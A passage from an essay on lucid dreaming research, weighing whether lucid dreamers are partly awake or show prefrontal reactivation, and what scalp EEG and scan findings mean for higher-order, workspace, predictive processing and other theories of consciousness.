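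*The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* goes further than Hobson and argues that dreamers partly wake up to signal. In the pooled recordings, lucid dreams differ clearly from waking, so it is unlikely that dreamers are partly awake throughout a lucid dream. A partial awakening is harder to rule out at the moment of the signal. Demirel and colleagues found that alpha activity at the scalp rose from about two seconds before the first signal to three seconds after it, and bursts of alpha activity often accompany arousal. However, they could not trace the rise to any part of the cortex, and many dreamers go on dreaming and signalling for some time afterwards.

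Lucid dreams are close to ordinary REM sleep. This also weakens the sceptical idea that only lucid dreams are experiences, because that idea relied on lucid dreamers being partly awake.

### What the theories can take from this

Prefrontal reactivation may well happen in lucid dreams, but nobody has established that it does. The evidence consists of a scan of one dreamer, an EEG signal that probably came from the eyes, and studies of people who were awake. Recent reviews still often treat the reactivation as a fact. *A narrative review on the neurobiology of lucid dreaming*, from January 2026, lists heightened dorsolateral and ventromedial prefrontal activity among the mechanisms of lucid dreaming, and *Virtual reality as a metacognitive training tool for lucid dreaming* says that neurobiological evidence supports the "hybrid characterization". BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of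 Lucid Dreaming* is more accurate in calling the picture of which areas are active "still quite fuzzy".

If scans of many more lucid dreamers confirmed the extra brain activity, that would help to show what reflection requires. But it would not support higher-order theories, because the extra activity could come entirely from the extra thought, "I am dreaming".

If lucid dreaming does involve more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, that could be a problem for Lau's account of dreams as false alarms, because Sebastián objects that a working dorsolateral prefrontal cortex ought to end the dream. Lau could answer that the area recovers only in part, or that the neurons that support reflection are not the ones that reject sensory noise. Dresler's result also may not bear directly on Lau's account, because the dreamer had more activity in the right dorsolateral cortex, whereas the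 area that Lau and Passingham linked to reports of seeing is on the left.

Workspace theorists would expect the knowledge that one is dreaming to reach many systems at once, so that the dreamer can remember it, act on it and signal it. Stronger long-range connectivity in lucid dreams would fit this prediction. But defenders of any other theory could also expect stronger connectivity, since reflecting on a dream uses memory, language and voluntary control whether or not experience depends on them. Comparing lucid and non-lucid dreams also cannot test Dehaene's claim about prefrontal neurons, because that claim applies to both.

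The lack of large differences between lucid and ordinary dreams is consistent with recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, but does not favour them over their rivals. Predictive processing offers an explanation of lucidity. De Pisapia and colleagues cite a proposal by Simor and colleagues that prediction errors in a strange dream can prompt the brain to build a new model of its own state. Activity in the temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus would be compatible with this proposal, but evidence that the errors precede lucidity would support it more strongly.

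The scalp recordings also weaken the earlier argument from EEG against workspace theory. Lucid dreamers remember instructions, judge their own state and act on that judgement, yet their EEG power barely differs from that of ordinary REM sleep. The 2023 study by Türker and colleagues, *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, found that when people with narcolepsy were in lucid REM sleep, neither EEG complexity nor the power of slow or fast activity before a stimulus differed between stimuli they responded to and those they did not. If such measures can miss abilities that dreamers are plainly using, they could also miss a brief broadcast or a higher-order representation in an ordinary dream. Critics who rely on scalp EEG to show that frontal cortex contributes nothing to dreams should therefore be less confident.
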